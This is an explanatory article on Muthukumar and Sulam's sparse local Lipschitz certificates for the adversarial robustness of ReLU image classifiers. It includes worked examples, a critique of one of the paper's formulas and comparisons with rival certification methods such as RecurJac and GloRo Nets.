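# Muthukumar and Sulam on sparse local Lipschitz predictors and adversarial robustness

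## Robustness certificates, Lipschitz constants and the origin of the paper

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a classifier to keep its answer when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. In *Adversarial Robustness of Sparse Local Lipschitz Predictors*, Muthukumar and Sulam (2023) study two aspects of it in neural networks. The first is certified robustness, which concerns how large a change to a given input a trained network can provably withstand. The second is robust generalization, which concerns how well a network that resists attack on its training examples will resist attack on new data. They analyze both using a property they call sparse local Lipschitzness (SLL), which describes a network's sensitivity near each input, counting only the neurons that could become active there.

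Both authors worked at Johns Hopkins University, Ramchandran Muthukumar in computer science and Jeremias Sulam in biomedical engineering. The SIAM Journal on Mathematics of Data Science received their manuscript on 17 February 2022, accepted a revised version in May 2023 and published it online on 30 October 2023.

### Adversarial examples and certified radii

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gives a different answer. The name comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and used optimization to look for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. For every network and sample they studied, they found a change that was barely visible. They made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a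 varied set of photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

Random noise does much less harm than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, and about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Networks with a different design or different training data also misclassified many of the altered images, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

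*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that networks are vulnerable to small perturbations because they behave largely linearly. A linear unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so many tiny changes can add up. If a unit's weights on the 784 pixels of an MNIST image are all +1 or −1, shifting each pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by 7.84.

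Researchers proposed many defences, and others then weakened them with stronger or better-tuned attacks. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace this pattern in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*. A failed attack shows only that one search found no perturbation that changes the predicted label. A certificate proves that the label cannot change within a certain distance of the input, called the certified radius. The distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

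The guarantee covers only the stability of a prediction, so a network that is confidently wrong at an input stays wrong throughout the certified ball. Brau and colleagues also point out that robustness and the ability to certify it are logically independent, so a network may be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. A small certified radius can therefore result from either a weak proof or a fragile network, and Muthukumar and Sulam set out to improve the proof.

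### The standard certificate

A classifier of this kind computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Its margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score among the other classes. If the scores are 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "horse", the margin is 2.

A stack of layers computes the scores. A ReLU layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and replaces every negative result with zero. Each row of the matrix belongs to one neuron. For the input (0.6, 0.8), a neuron with weights (3, 4) and bias −6 computes 1.8 + 3.2 − 6 = −1, so it outputs zero, which makes it inactive at this input. All the layers before the last make up the representation map Φ, and a final matrix A turns the representation into scores.

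The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. It is 3 for the function 3x + 1 and 1 for the ReLU operation. The operator norm of a matrix, written ‖A‖, is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has operator norm 3, because it sends (1, 0) to (3, 0) and stretches no vector by more. The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer equals the operator norm of its weight matrix, since the bias cancels when one output is subtracted from another.

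The certificate follows in a few steps. Let a perturbation have length d, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of Φ. The representation moves by at most L × d. The final matrix stretches that movement by at most ‖A‖, so the vector of scores moves by at most ‖A‖ × L × d, and no single score can move further than the whole vector does. At worst the winning score falls by this amount while a rival rises by it, so the margin shrinks by at most twice as much. The label therefore stands for every perturbation shorter than

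certified radius = margin / (2 × ‖A‖ × L).

With a margin of 2, ‖A‖ = 1 and L = 10, the radius is 0.1.

The factor 2 that Muthukumar and Sulam use is slightly larger than necessary. Two scores cannot both move by the full length of the change, because the squares of their movements add up to at most the square of that length. Brau and colleagues give the Euclidean certificate with √2 instead of 2, which makes the radius about 41 percent larger.

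In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) used the same relation between margin and Lipschitz constant to build a certification method that was computationally efficient enough for large networks. Muthukumar and Sulam present their certificate as a generalization of that result.

### Why the global bound is loose

Everything in the formula is easy to obtain except L. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, so no efficient general method exists unless P equals NP. The usual substitute is the product of the layers' operator norms. If one layer stretches vectors by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 4, the pair stretches them by at most 12. Scaman and Virmaux credit the first bound of this sort to Szegedy and colleagues.

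This product, the global bound, is never smaller than the true Lipschitz constant, so a radius computed from it is always valid. But the bound is often far larger than the true constant, which makes the radius proportionally smaller.

Part of the excess in the global bound comes from multiplying worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose the first layer triples the first coordinate and halves the second, while the next layer halves the first and triples the second. Each layer has norm 3, so the global bound is 9. But together the two layers multiply each coordinate by 1.5, so the true constant is 1.5. The global bound is exact only when each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most.

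Scaman and Virmaux estimated how much the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can overstate the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. They assumed that each layer stretches its input mainly in one direction, and that the directions of successive layers are random relative to one another. Each activation step between layers then cuts the true stretch to about 1/π of what the product gives. A network with five linear layers has four such steps, so the global bound would be too large by a factor of about π⁴, or 97. They present this as the most that a better estimate could gain, since the directions in a trained network are not independent and the second-strongest stretch may not be negligible.

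Exact Lipschitz constants can be computed for small networks. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, compared them with faster estimates, including SeqLip, Scaman and Virmaux's refinement of the product. SeqLip was too high by several hundred percent in some tests and by more than 14,000 percent in others. Some of that error may arise because these tests measured the gradient by its largest entry, while SeqLip uses Euclidean lengths. Another of their experiments is more relevant to Muthukumar and Sulam's idea. As they widened a network, the exact constant rose only a little while the error of the efficient estimates kept growing.

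The global bound also counts inactive neurons. An inactive neuron outputs zero, and a perturbation too small to activate it leaves that output unchanged. In the example above, suppose the neuron that triples the first coordinate is inactive at some input and stays inactive under small perturbations. Near that input, the layer multiplies the size of a change by at most 0.5, but the global bound still uses a factor of 3.

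Muthukumar and Sulam trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST and found that at most half the neurons in each layer were active at any test input. Deleting the rows of inactive neurons from a weight matrix never raises its operator norm and often lowers it. They therefore see "an inefficiency" in methods that compute a Lipschitz constant for the full network, and report that the reduced matrices improve on the global constant two- to threefold in typical settings.

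A better estimate of the global Lipschitz constant would not remove this second kind of waste. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization, gives much tighter estimates than the product of norms. But as *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) recounts, the earlier methods of this type bounded the constant over the whole input space. Even the exact global constant has to hold where the network is most sensitive, so it understates the safe distance at points where the network is less sensitive. A certificate needs a bound that holds near the input in question and a guarantee of how far from that input the bound holds.

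### Sparse coding and the encoder gap

The authors had already worked out such a bound for a different model. In 2020 Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora, in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, studied classifiers that first rewrite the input as a combination of a few building blocks. The blocks, called atoms, are vectors of length 1, and they form the columns of a matrix D, the dictionary. To encode an input x, the model finds the coefficients z that minimize

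½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Statisticians know this as the Lasso problem. The squared term favours an accurate reconstruction, and the penalty λ drives many coefficients to exactly zero. A linear classifier then acts on z, so the Lasso plays the part of the representation map.

The zeros are stable because an atom enters the code only when its correlation with the residual reaches λ in absolute value. The residual, x − Dz, is the part of the input that the code fails to reproduce, and the correlation is an inner product. An atom with a nonzero coefficient has an absolute correlation of exactly λ. For an atom with a zero coefficient, the absolute correlation is at most λ, and the shortfall measures how far the atom is from entering the code. If λ is 0.3 and the atom's correlation is 0.1, the shortfall is 0.2.

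The encoder gap, which Sulam and colleagues took from earlier work by Nishant Mehta and Alexander Gray, reduces this to one number per input. For a dictionary of p atoms and a chosen number s, the gap τ is the largest value for which some p − s atoms all fall short of λ by at least τ. Here s counts the atoms that may be in use (the possible nonzeros), whereas the 2023 paper's sparsity level counts zeros.

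*Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020) proves in its appendix that a gap larger than twice the perturbation keeps those atoms at zero. A perturbation of length ν shifts the input by ν and, as the proof shows, shifts the reconstruction Dz by at most ν, so the residual changes by at most 2ν. Because the atoms have length 1, no atom's correlation with the residual can change by more than 2ν. If an atom's gap is larger than 2ν, its correlation therefore stays below λ and its coefficient stays at zero. The idle atom above has a gap of 0.2, so it stays out of the code under any perturbation shorter than 0.1.

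Once p − s coefficients are fixed at zero, only s atoms can account for any change in the code. Sulam and colleagues assume that small groups of atoms are nearly perpendicular, and they express the departure from this ideal by a constant η between 0 and 1. The code then moves by at most ν / √(1 − η). Combining this with the margin gives their certificate. The label cannot change as long as the perturbation is no longer than the smaller of

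τ / 2 and margin × √(1 − η) / c,

where c is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. The left-hand limit keeps the zeros in place, and the right-hand one keeps the resulting movement within the margin. Raising s widens the gap but weakens the control over η, so the authors compute the radius for every s and take the best. Computing η itself is intractable in general, and they replace it with an upper bound based on the correlations between atoms.

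Muthukumar and Sulam tested the certificate on MNIST with a dictionary of 256 atoms, training one model with λ = 0.2 and another with λ = 0.3. They compared it with randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote. On 200 test samples, the two methods gave comparable certified accuracy, which is the share of samples that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. Smoothing requires a new classifier for each noise level and heavy computation, and its guarantee holds only with high probability (they allowed a failure rate of 0.01 percent). The encoder-gap certificate is deterministic and doesn't change the trained model.

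The comparison is small and covers only short distances. The gap cannot exceed λ, so no certified radius can exceed λ/2, which is 0.1 for one model and 0.15 for the other. A larger λ raises this limit but produces cruder codes, which reduces accuracy.

Sulam and colleagues ended their 2020 paper by suggesting that similar principles could apply to other kinds of representation. The 2023 paper does this and recovers the sparse coding certificate as a special case, except for one constant. In an appendix to the preprint, *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, Muthukumar and Sulam (2022) restate the earlier lemma in their new terms. The zeros in the code stay zero under perturbations of up to half the encoder gap, and within that distance the code changes at a rate of at most 1/√(1 − η). The general theorem divides the margin by 2‖A‖, while the 2020 certificate divides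 it by c, which is at most √2 × ‖A‖, so the older formula is somewhat sharper for sparse coding. The newer theorem applies to any representation map whose zeros stay zero under small perturbations. In a ReLU network, those zeros are the inactive neurons.

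## How the sparse local certificate works

### The definition and the main theorem

To certify an input x, Muthukumar and Sulam need to know how fast the representation map Φ can change near x and which of its zeros stay zero there. Their Definition 4.1 combines the two requirements. Fix a sparsity level for the input, s_in, and one for the representation, s_out. Φ is sparse local Lipschitz at x if there are a set I of s_out output positions, a local radius r and a local Lipschitz scale l such that

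‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ l × ‖x′ − x‖, with Φ(x′) and Φ(x) both zero at every position in I,

for every x′ that lies within distance r of x and shares a set of s_in zeros with it. The set I is the stable inactive set. All three quantities depend on the input and on the sparsity levels.

The condition on the input's zeros matters inside a deep network, where the stable zeros of one layer are inputs to the next. For the network as a whole, s_in is 0 because an attacker may change any pixel.

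Theorem 4.3 turns the definition into a certificate. The predicted label cannot change under any perturbation no longer than

certified radius = the smaller of r and margin / (2 × ‖A‖ × l).

The proof is the standard argument with l in place of the global constant L. The first limit keeps the perturbation inside the region where l is valid, and the second keeps the margin from falling below zero.

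As in the standard certificate, √2 could replace 2. This would enlarge only the margin limit, so it would not improve the certificate at inputs where the local radius is smaller than that limit.

### Computing the radius and the scale for one layer

Lemma 4.7 gives r and l for a ReLU layer. A neuron with weight row w and bias b computes its pre-activation, w·t + b, from the layer's input t. Moving t by a distance d changes the pre-activation by at most ‖w‖ × d. A neuron whose pre-activation is −a therefore stays off until the input moves at least a / ‖w‖. The neuron with weights (3, 4) and bias −6 has a pre-activation of −1 at the input (0.6, 0.8). Its weight row has length 5, so it stays off under every perturbation of up to 0.2.

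The method divides each pre-activation by the length of its weight row and takes the neurons with the s most negative results as the stable inactive set. The least negative of these is the closest to switching on, and its distance from that point is the local radius. Deleting the s rows from the weight matrix leaves a smaller matrix whose operator norm is the local Lipschitz scale. These rows can be deleted because their neurons output zero both before and after any perturbation within the radius, so they contribute nothing to the change in output. ReLU cannot increase the difference in any of the remaining outputs.

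Inactive neurons outside the chosen set keep their rows in the matrix. The bound still holds if these neurons switch on or if active neurons switch off.

Raising s removes more rows, which lowers the scale or leaves it unchanged. It also requires neurons closer to their thresholds to stay inactive, which lowers the local radius or leaves it unchanged. A lower scale helps the certificate but a lower radius can hurt it, so for many inputs the best s lies between the extremes. At s = 0, no neurons have to stay inactive, so the local radius is infinite and the scale is the norm of the full matrix, which gives the global bound. Since s = 0 is always available, the best sparse local certificate is never smaller than the one from the global bound.

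Computing the radius adds one normalization and one sort per layer. The scale takes more computation because each input has its own submatrix. The lemma also extends to other ways of measuring perturbations, provided the row lengths and operator norms use the matching norms.

### A worked example

An example network has two inputs, one hidden layer of three neurons and two classes. At the input (1, 0), the hidden layer computes the following.

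| Neuron | Weights | Bias | Pre-activation | Pre-activation / row length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (−3, 0) | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 2) | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The representation is (1, 0, 0). The classifier's rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), so the scores are 1 and 0 and the margin is 1. The rows are perpendicular and have length 1, so ‖A‖ = 1.

Neurons 2 and 3 are both inactive, but neuron 2 is ten times as far from activating as neuron 3. The sparsity level can be 0, 1 or 2.

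| s | Neurons required to stay off | Local radius | Scale | Margin / (2 × scale) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | infinite | √10 ≈ 3.16 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Requiring only neuron 2 to stay off gives the best result, because it removes the row responsible for most of the global bound while still allowing neuron 3 to switch on. Requiring both neurons to stay off gives the lowest scale, but the certificate then ends at 0.1, where neuron 3 reaches its threshold, which is worse than using the global bound.

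The nearest point where the two scores are equal is about (0.67, 0.52), at a distance of 0.615, so even the best of the three certificates covers less than half the true safe distance. Using √2 would raise that certificate to 0.354. Most of the remaining gap arises because the certificate multiplies the largest stretch of the hidden layer by the largest stretch of the classifier, although no single perturbation produces both in full. The bound also assumes neuron 3 responds immediately, but the input has to move by 0.1 before it does.

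### Several layers

In a deeper network, a perturbation may have grown by the time it reaches a later layer. Lemma 4.4 accounts for this. If the layers before layer n have a combined scale of l₁ × … × lₙ₋₁, a perturbation δ of the input changes what layer n receives by at most l₁ × … × lₙ₋₁ × ‖δ‖. This must not exceed the layer's own radius rₙ. The local radius of a network with K layers is therefore the smallest, over all n, of

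rₙ / (l₁ × … × lₙ₋₁),

with nothing to divide by at the first layer. The scale of the whole map is the product l₁ × … × l_K. Each layer's matrix loses the rows of its own stable inactive neurons and the columns that belong to those of the layer before.

Suppose the example had a second hidden layer with a neuron 0.6 away from switching on. With s = 1 in the first layer, that layer's scale is 2, so the later neuron stays off under perturbations of up to 0.3. With s = 0, the limit would be 0.6 / √10, or 0.19. Choosing zeros in an early layer therefore keeps neurons in later layers off under larger perturbations, as long as those perturbations stay within the early layer's own radius.

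Corollary 4.8 combines these results into one formula for feedforward networks. In both the journal and the preprint, the formula divides each layer's radius by the scales of all layers up to and including that layer. Neither the lemma nor the corollary's proof justifies dividing by the layer's own scale. The printed formula is too cautious when that layer's norm is above 1, but it can certify too large a radius when the norm is below 1.

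The error shows up if neuron 1's weights are changed to (0.5, 0), neuron 3's weights to (0, 200) and neuron 3's bias to −20. Neuron 3 is still 0.1 from switching on, and the margin is now 0.5. At s = 2 the remaining matrix has norm 0.5, so the printed formula gives a local radius of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The margin limit is 0.5, so the certificate is 0.2. But at the input (1, 0.11), which is 0.11 away, neuron 3 outputs 2 and the second class wins by 1.6 to 0.5. The form in Lemma 4.4 gives the correct radius, 0.1. The error does not affect the search procedure, which follows the lemma.

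### Finding the best sparsity levels

Each layer has its own sparsity level, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with depth. Two hidden layers of 500 neurons already allow up to about 250,000. Muthukumar and Sulam avoid trying them all by guessing the certified radius first. For a trial value ν, their Algorithm 4.1 proceeds as follows:

1. At the first layer, choose the largest s whose local radius is at least ν.
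2. Multiply ν by the norm of the reduced matrix. This bounds the perturbation that enters the next layer.
3. At the next layer, choose the largest s whose local radius is at least this new bound, and continue in the same way to the last layer.

The resulting sparsity levels are valid for ν by construction. The search then checks whether ν is at most margin / (2 × ‖A‖ × l), where l is the product of the reduced norms. If it is, ν is safe and the search moves to a larger value; otherwise it moves to a smaller one.

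The search starts with the interval from 0 to ‖x‖, which is 1 in the example, and halves the interval at each step. The first trial value is 0.5. Neuron 2 can stay off at that distance and neuron 3 cannot, so the algorithm returns s = 1. The margin limit is then 0.25, so 0.5 fails. The next trial value, 0.25, also gives s = 1 and passes. The values 0.375 and 0.3125 then fail, and the search converges to 0.25. With an interval of length 1 and a tolerance of one millionth, the search takes about 20 steps.

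This procedure finds the best certificate because ReLU layers have a property Muthukumar and Sulam call monotone ordering. Requiring more zeros in a layer's input or output never raises its scale. Fixing more zeros in the input never reduces the local radius, while requiring more in the output never increases it. Once ν is fixed, the best choice at one layer therefore doesn't conflict with the best choice at another. Keeping as many neurons as possible off in the first layer gives the smallest perturbation at the second, which allows the most neurons to stay off there.

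Lemma 4.6 shows that, under monotone ordering, the algorithm's sparsity level at every layer is at least as high as in any other choice valid for ν. So if ν fails the margin check, no other choice of sparsity levels could have certified it. Without monotone ordering, the answer would still be valid, but a better one might exist. The guarantee covers only certificates of this form, so the search in the example stops at 0.25 even though the true distance is 0.615.

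Muthukumar and Sulam cap the search at ‖x‖ because, they say, the certified radius cannot exceed it. This holds for a network without biases, which gives every class the same score at the zero input, but it can fail for a network with biases. For example, an all-black image, coded as zeros, has length 0, so the search would assign it a certified radius of 0 however stable its prediction was. Starting from a larger interval would fix this.

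### The reduced network

Deleting the rows and columns of the stable inactive neurons from every layer produces a smaller network, the reduced network, which computes the same scores as the original within the local radius. Muthukumar and Sulam call this "input-specific pruning" because each input has its own reduced network and the trained model does not change.

In the example with s = 1, the reduced network contains neurons 1 and 3. It agrees with the original everywhere within distance 1 of the input, and it is still nonlinear there. At (1, 0.2), neuron 3 has switched on and outputs 0.2, which gives the second class a score of 0.16. The reduced network computes this score correctly because it keeps neuron 3 and its ReLU. A linear formula that holds at (1, 0) would give a score of 0.

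The norms of the full matrices can therefore be a poor guide to robustness. Earlier experiments had found that Parseval networks, whose layers have norms close to 1, were more robust. Muthukumar and Sulam point out that it is enough for the reduced matrices to have such norms. The difference between full and reduced norms compounds with depth. If each of four layers has norm 1.5 in full and 0.8 after reduction, the global bound is about 5.1 and the local scale is about 0.41.

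### How this differs from local linearity

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, and within each region every neuron stays either on or off, so the network is a single linear function plus a constant. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019), in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, derived the distance from an input to the nearest boundary of its region. For each neuron, they divide the size of its pre-activation by the length of that pre-activation's gradient with respect to the input, and the smallest result is the distance. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) also gives the radius of the ball on which a network stays linear as the distance to the nearest of these neuron boundaries.

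Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, built a certificate on the same distance. They also compute the distance at which the linear function in the input's region would change the label. If this is no greater than the distance to the region's boundary, it is the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. Otherwise, the distance to the boundary is a valid certified radius. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) distinguishes the same two cases. In the worked example, the linear function would change the label at a distance of 1, but the region ends at 0.1, so the certificate is 0.1.

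With this approach, a single neuron close to its threshold is enough to make the certificate tiny. Croce and colleagues report that the regions of normally trained networks are too small for meaningful guarantees. Training may make the problem worse. Balestriero and colleagues found that training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, increased the number of data points close to a boundary.

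Croce and colleagues respond by adding a training penalty that pushes both the region boundaries and the decision boundary away from the training points. In the resulting networks, they could compute the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example for up to 99 percent of test points, depending on the dataset. The sparse local certificate works on a trained network without changing it. When a neuron is nearly active, a lower sparsity level leaves it out of the stable set, so the radius can grow past the point where that neuron activates.

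Muthukumar and Sulam describe the distance to the region boundary as a version of their local radius, with s set to the number of inactive neurons in each layer. The two correspond only loosely, because the boundary distance also accounts for active neurons that are about to switch off, which the sparse local radius leaves out at every s. In deep networks, the boundary formula uses the actual gradient of each neuron, while Lemma 4.4 uses a product of norms that can be much larger. The boundary formula may therefore give the longer distance for a particular inactive neuron in a late layer, so neither method is better at every input.

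Linear regions also help to describe robustness across a whole dataset. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2024) measure how densely the regions are packed where the data lie. They prove that this density limits how much the function varies over the data distribution, and that networks that learn low-dimensional features have a lower density. This links feature learning to robustness but does not give a certified radius for an individual input.

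### The slack that remains

The local Lipschitz scale is still a product of norms, so it multiplies worst cases that may not occur together. For one network trained without regularization, Tsuzuku and colleagues computed a global bound 39.9 times the largest gradient they could find anywhere, while moving from the global to the local constant gained only a factor of 1.13. Both figures depend on a search that may have missed steeper points, but they suggest that in such a network most of the excess comes from the multiplication and locality alone gains little.

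Deleting rows and columns removes some of this excess. Muthukumar and Sulam also note that any algorithm for estimating Lipschitz constants could run on the reduced network instead of the full one. To yield a certificate, the algorithm would have to return an upper bound. If that bound were tighter than the product of reduced norms, it could replace the product in the margin limit. The sorted pre-activations would still determine where the bound applies.

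## What the experiments show and how rival methods compare

### The certification experiments

The remaining slack matters more for some networks than for others. Muthukumar and Sulam tested their certification procedure, SparseLip, on MNIST and on SVHN, which contains house numbers cropped from street photographs. They used fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 500 neurons and trained them by stochastic gradient descent for 2,000 steps of 100 images each, fewer than four passes through the training data. They then computed certificates for 5,000 held-out images from MNIST and 12,000 from SVHN.

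Each network was trained with orthogonality regularization at a strength of 0, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. This penalty pushes the rows of each weight matrix towards being perpendicular. It scales every row to length 1, takes the inner product of each pair and adds up the squares. Perpendicular rows keep the operator norm low because no single input direction can produce a large output from all of them. For 500 rows of length 1, the norm is 22.4 if the rows are identical and 1 if they are perpendicular. The penalty ignores the rows' actual lengths, so a trained layer can still have a norm well above 1.

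Muthukumar and Sulam plotted each network's certified accuracy against the size of the perturbation. They also ran several attacks and recorded the smallest adversarial perturbation found for each input. The true safe distance lies between the certified radius and the size of that perturbation.

The two rival methods, FastLip and RecurJac, also bound a network's sensitivity near each input, but they do so using its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. For a given perturbation size, they determine which neurons must stay on, which must stay off and which could do either. From this they compute a range for each entry of the Jacobian, layer by layer, and then bound the matrix's norm. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* that FastLip is a weaker special case of RecurJac.

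Without regularization, RecurJac had the highest certified accuracy, and SparseLip did about as well as FastLip. With regularization, SparseLip had the highest certified accuracy on MNIST and was among the best on SVHN, while RecurJac and FastLip did much worse than they had without it. Regularization also improved the networks' accuracy under attack.

The reversal probably occurs because the methods lose precision in different places. SparseLip multiplies the norms of the layers, so its bound is much too loose when those norms are large and their worst cases do not coincide. RecurJac avoids much of this looseness by following individual entries through the network. But it bounds each entry separately, and there may be no single pattern of active neurons that produces all the worst values at once.

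A small orthogonal network shows how this loosens the bound. Suppose it has two neurons with weight rows (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and an output that adds them with weights of 0.71 each. Each neuron could be on or off. The product of norms bounds the gradient's length by 1, which is exact. Bounding each entry separately gives 1 (both neurons on) and 0.5 (one neuron on), for a total length of 1.12. With 512 neurons built on the same pattern, the entrywise bound is about 11, while the product of norms is still 1.

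SparseLip was also considerably faster. Muthukumar and Sulam timed certification on batches of 100 inputs, using networks of increasing depth with 100 neurons per layer. Those layers are narrow, so the timings provide little evidence of how certification time grows with width.

### Whether full layers need norms near one

Moustapha Cissé and colleagues introduced Parseval networks in 2017. Muthukumar and Sulam claim, against that approach, that only the reduced matrices need norms close to 1. Their theorem implies this for the certificate, provided the local radius is also large enough.

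The experiments do not test whether a network with large full norms can reach high certified accuracy when its reduced norms are small. SparseLip compared best with its rivals on networks regularized towards orthogonality with a penalty from the Parseval work. Muthukumar and Sulam did not train any network with a penalty on the reduced norms themselves.

Orthogonality also limits how much deleting neurons can lower a matrix's norm. If the rows are exactly perpendicular, the norm equals the length of the longest row, so deleting any other row leaves it unchanged. In the second hidden layer, deleting columns can still lower the norm.

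Muthukumar and Sulam report a two- to threefold gain over the global bound, which is a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 per layer if spread evenly over two hidden layers. They also found that at most half of the neurons in each layer were active, but the method cannot delete all the inactive ones because some are close to their thresholds.

### The case for global bounds

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) argues that if training can make a network's layers well behaved, it may be simpler to train for a small global Lipschitz bound and skip local analysis. Its GloRo Nets have an extra output that means "cannot certify". The score for this output is the highest score any rival class could reach within a chosen radius of the input, plus the most the winning class's score could fall. Suppose the top two scores are 5 and 3, and each can change by at most 1 per unit of distance.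 For a radius of 0.5, the extra output scores 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4, which is below 5, so the prediction is certified. For a radius of 1.2, it scores 5.4, so the network abstains.

Because no training image is labeled "cannot certify", ordinary training penalizes the network whenever its global Lipschitz bound is too large to certify a correct answer. The bound is the usual product of the layers' operator norms.

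Leino and colleagues support the approach with a theorem. If some classifier can certify a finite set of points at radius ε using local Lipschitz constants, then there is another classifier that gives the same answers on those points and certifies all of them using its global constant. Certified points with different labels must be more than 2ε apart, since otherwise their certified balls would meet at a point with two labels. In the proof, the second classifier gives every location the label of its nearest point in the set, and its score is the distance to the boundary between labels. This score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and every point in the set is more than ε from the boundary, so the global certificate covers it.

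The theorem guarantees only that such a classifier exists. Leino and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find it, and that the computed bound may be too loose even if the true constant is small enough. The constructed classifier copies the label of the nearest known point, which may be a poor rule for new images. The theorem also doesn't help certify an existing network, which is the problem SparseLip addresses.

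The GloRo Net experiments are stronger evidence. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), a GloRo Net reached 58.4 percent certified accuracy, against 51.3 percent for the best earlier deterministic method. On MNIST, at a radius of 1.58, it reached 62.8 percent, against 47.9 percent. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set took 0.4 seconds, because the global Lipschitz bound is computed once and each certificate then requires a single run of the network. Randomized smoothing reached a higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, 64.2 percent, but took about ten hours and gave only a probabilistic guarantee.

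Leino and colleagues also measured how steep their CIFAR-10 networks were. "Steepest point found" and "average local steepness found" are lower limits because they come from a search.

| Network | Global bound | Steepest point found | Average local steepness found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | about 12 million | about 11 million | 96.2 |
| GloRo Net | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 |

In the standard network, almost all the excess came from using a global constant at inputs where the network was far less steep. In Tsuzuku and colleagues' unregularized network, however, local analysis alone gained little, so it helps some networks much more than others. GloRo training removed most of the excess, but the remaining bound was still about four times the average local steepness found, which left some room for a local method to improve it.

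### Training neurons to stay inactive

Like Muthukumar and Sulam, Huang and colleagues delete the weight-matrix rows and columns of neurons that cannot switch on near an input, then multiply the norms of what is left. They fix the perturbation size in advance, compute an interval for each neuron's pre-activation and delete the neuron if the whole interval is at or below zero. For a single trial radius, the search in SparseLip does much the same with Euclidean distances instead of intervals. Huang and colleagues' work appeared in 2021, before Muthukumar and Sulam submitted their manuscript, but the SIAM paper does not cite it.

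The main difference is that Huang and colleagues use the reduced norms during training, so the network can learn to make them small. They also cap each ReLU at a learned maximum. A neuron that stays above its cap has a constant output, like one that stays below zero, so the method can delete it too. A further penalty encourages neurons to stay in one of these two states. In their trained networks, the method could remove more than 45 percent of rows and columns.

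They added this to box constraint propagation (BCP), an earlier training method that combines a global Lipschitz bound with intervals for the neurons. They also tried it with MaxMin, an activation that outputs the larger and then the smaller of each pair of inputs. The table gives results for one convolutional architecture on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255.

| Method | Activation | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
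|---|---|---|---|
| BCP | ReLU | 65.7% | 51.3% |
| BCP, with reduced norms applied after training | ReLU | 65.7% | 51.8% |
| BCP, trained with reduced norms | capped ReLU | 70.7% | 54.3% |
| GloRo Net | MaxMin | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| BCP, trained with reduced norms | clipped MaxMin | 77.4% | 60.7% |

The method in the second row is the closest to SparseLip, since it analyses a finished network without changing it. It gained half a percentage point, compared with three points when the network was trained with the reduced norms. BCP had already lowered the global bound, so a local method had little room to improve on it. A network trained without such a constraint might gain more, but it would start from a much worse certificate.

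These results only modestly support the claim about Parseval networks. Early in training, the local method allowed a larger global bound than BCP did. But in the finished ReLU network, the global bound alone certified 51.0 percent of test images, and the reduced norms raised this to 54.3 percent, so the full norms had also stayed fairly small.

They also found that it matters which neurons are deleted. Their network had more neurons that could still vary than the BCP network did, yet its local bound was tighter. Training had apparently fixed the neurons that contributed most to the norms and left others free to help with classification. The number of inactive neurons, as in the finding that half of each layer is inactive, is therefore a poor measure of how much the bound will improve.

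Each input needs its own norm estimates, and estimating the norm of one reduced layer took 137 iterations on average. This extra computation is manageable because the local bound matters only for images that the global bound cannot certify and an attack cannot break. For the CIFAR-10 network, that was 13.8 percent of the test set.

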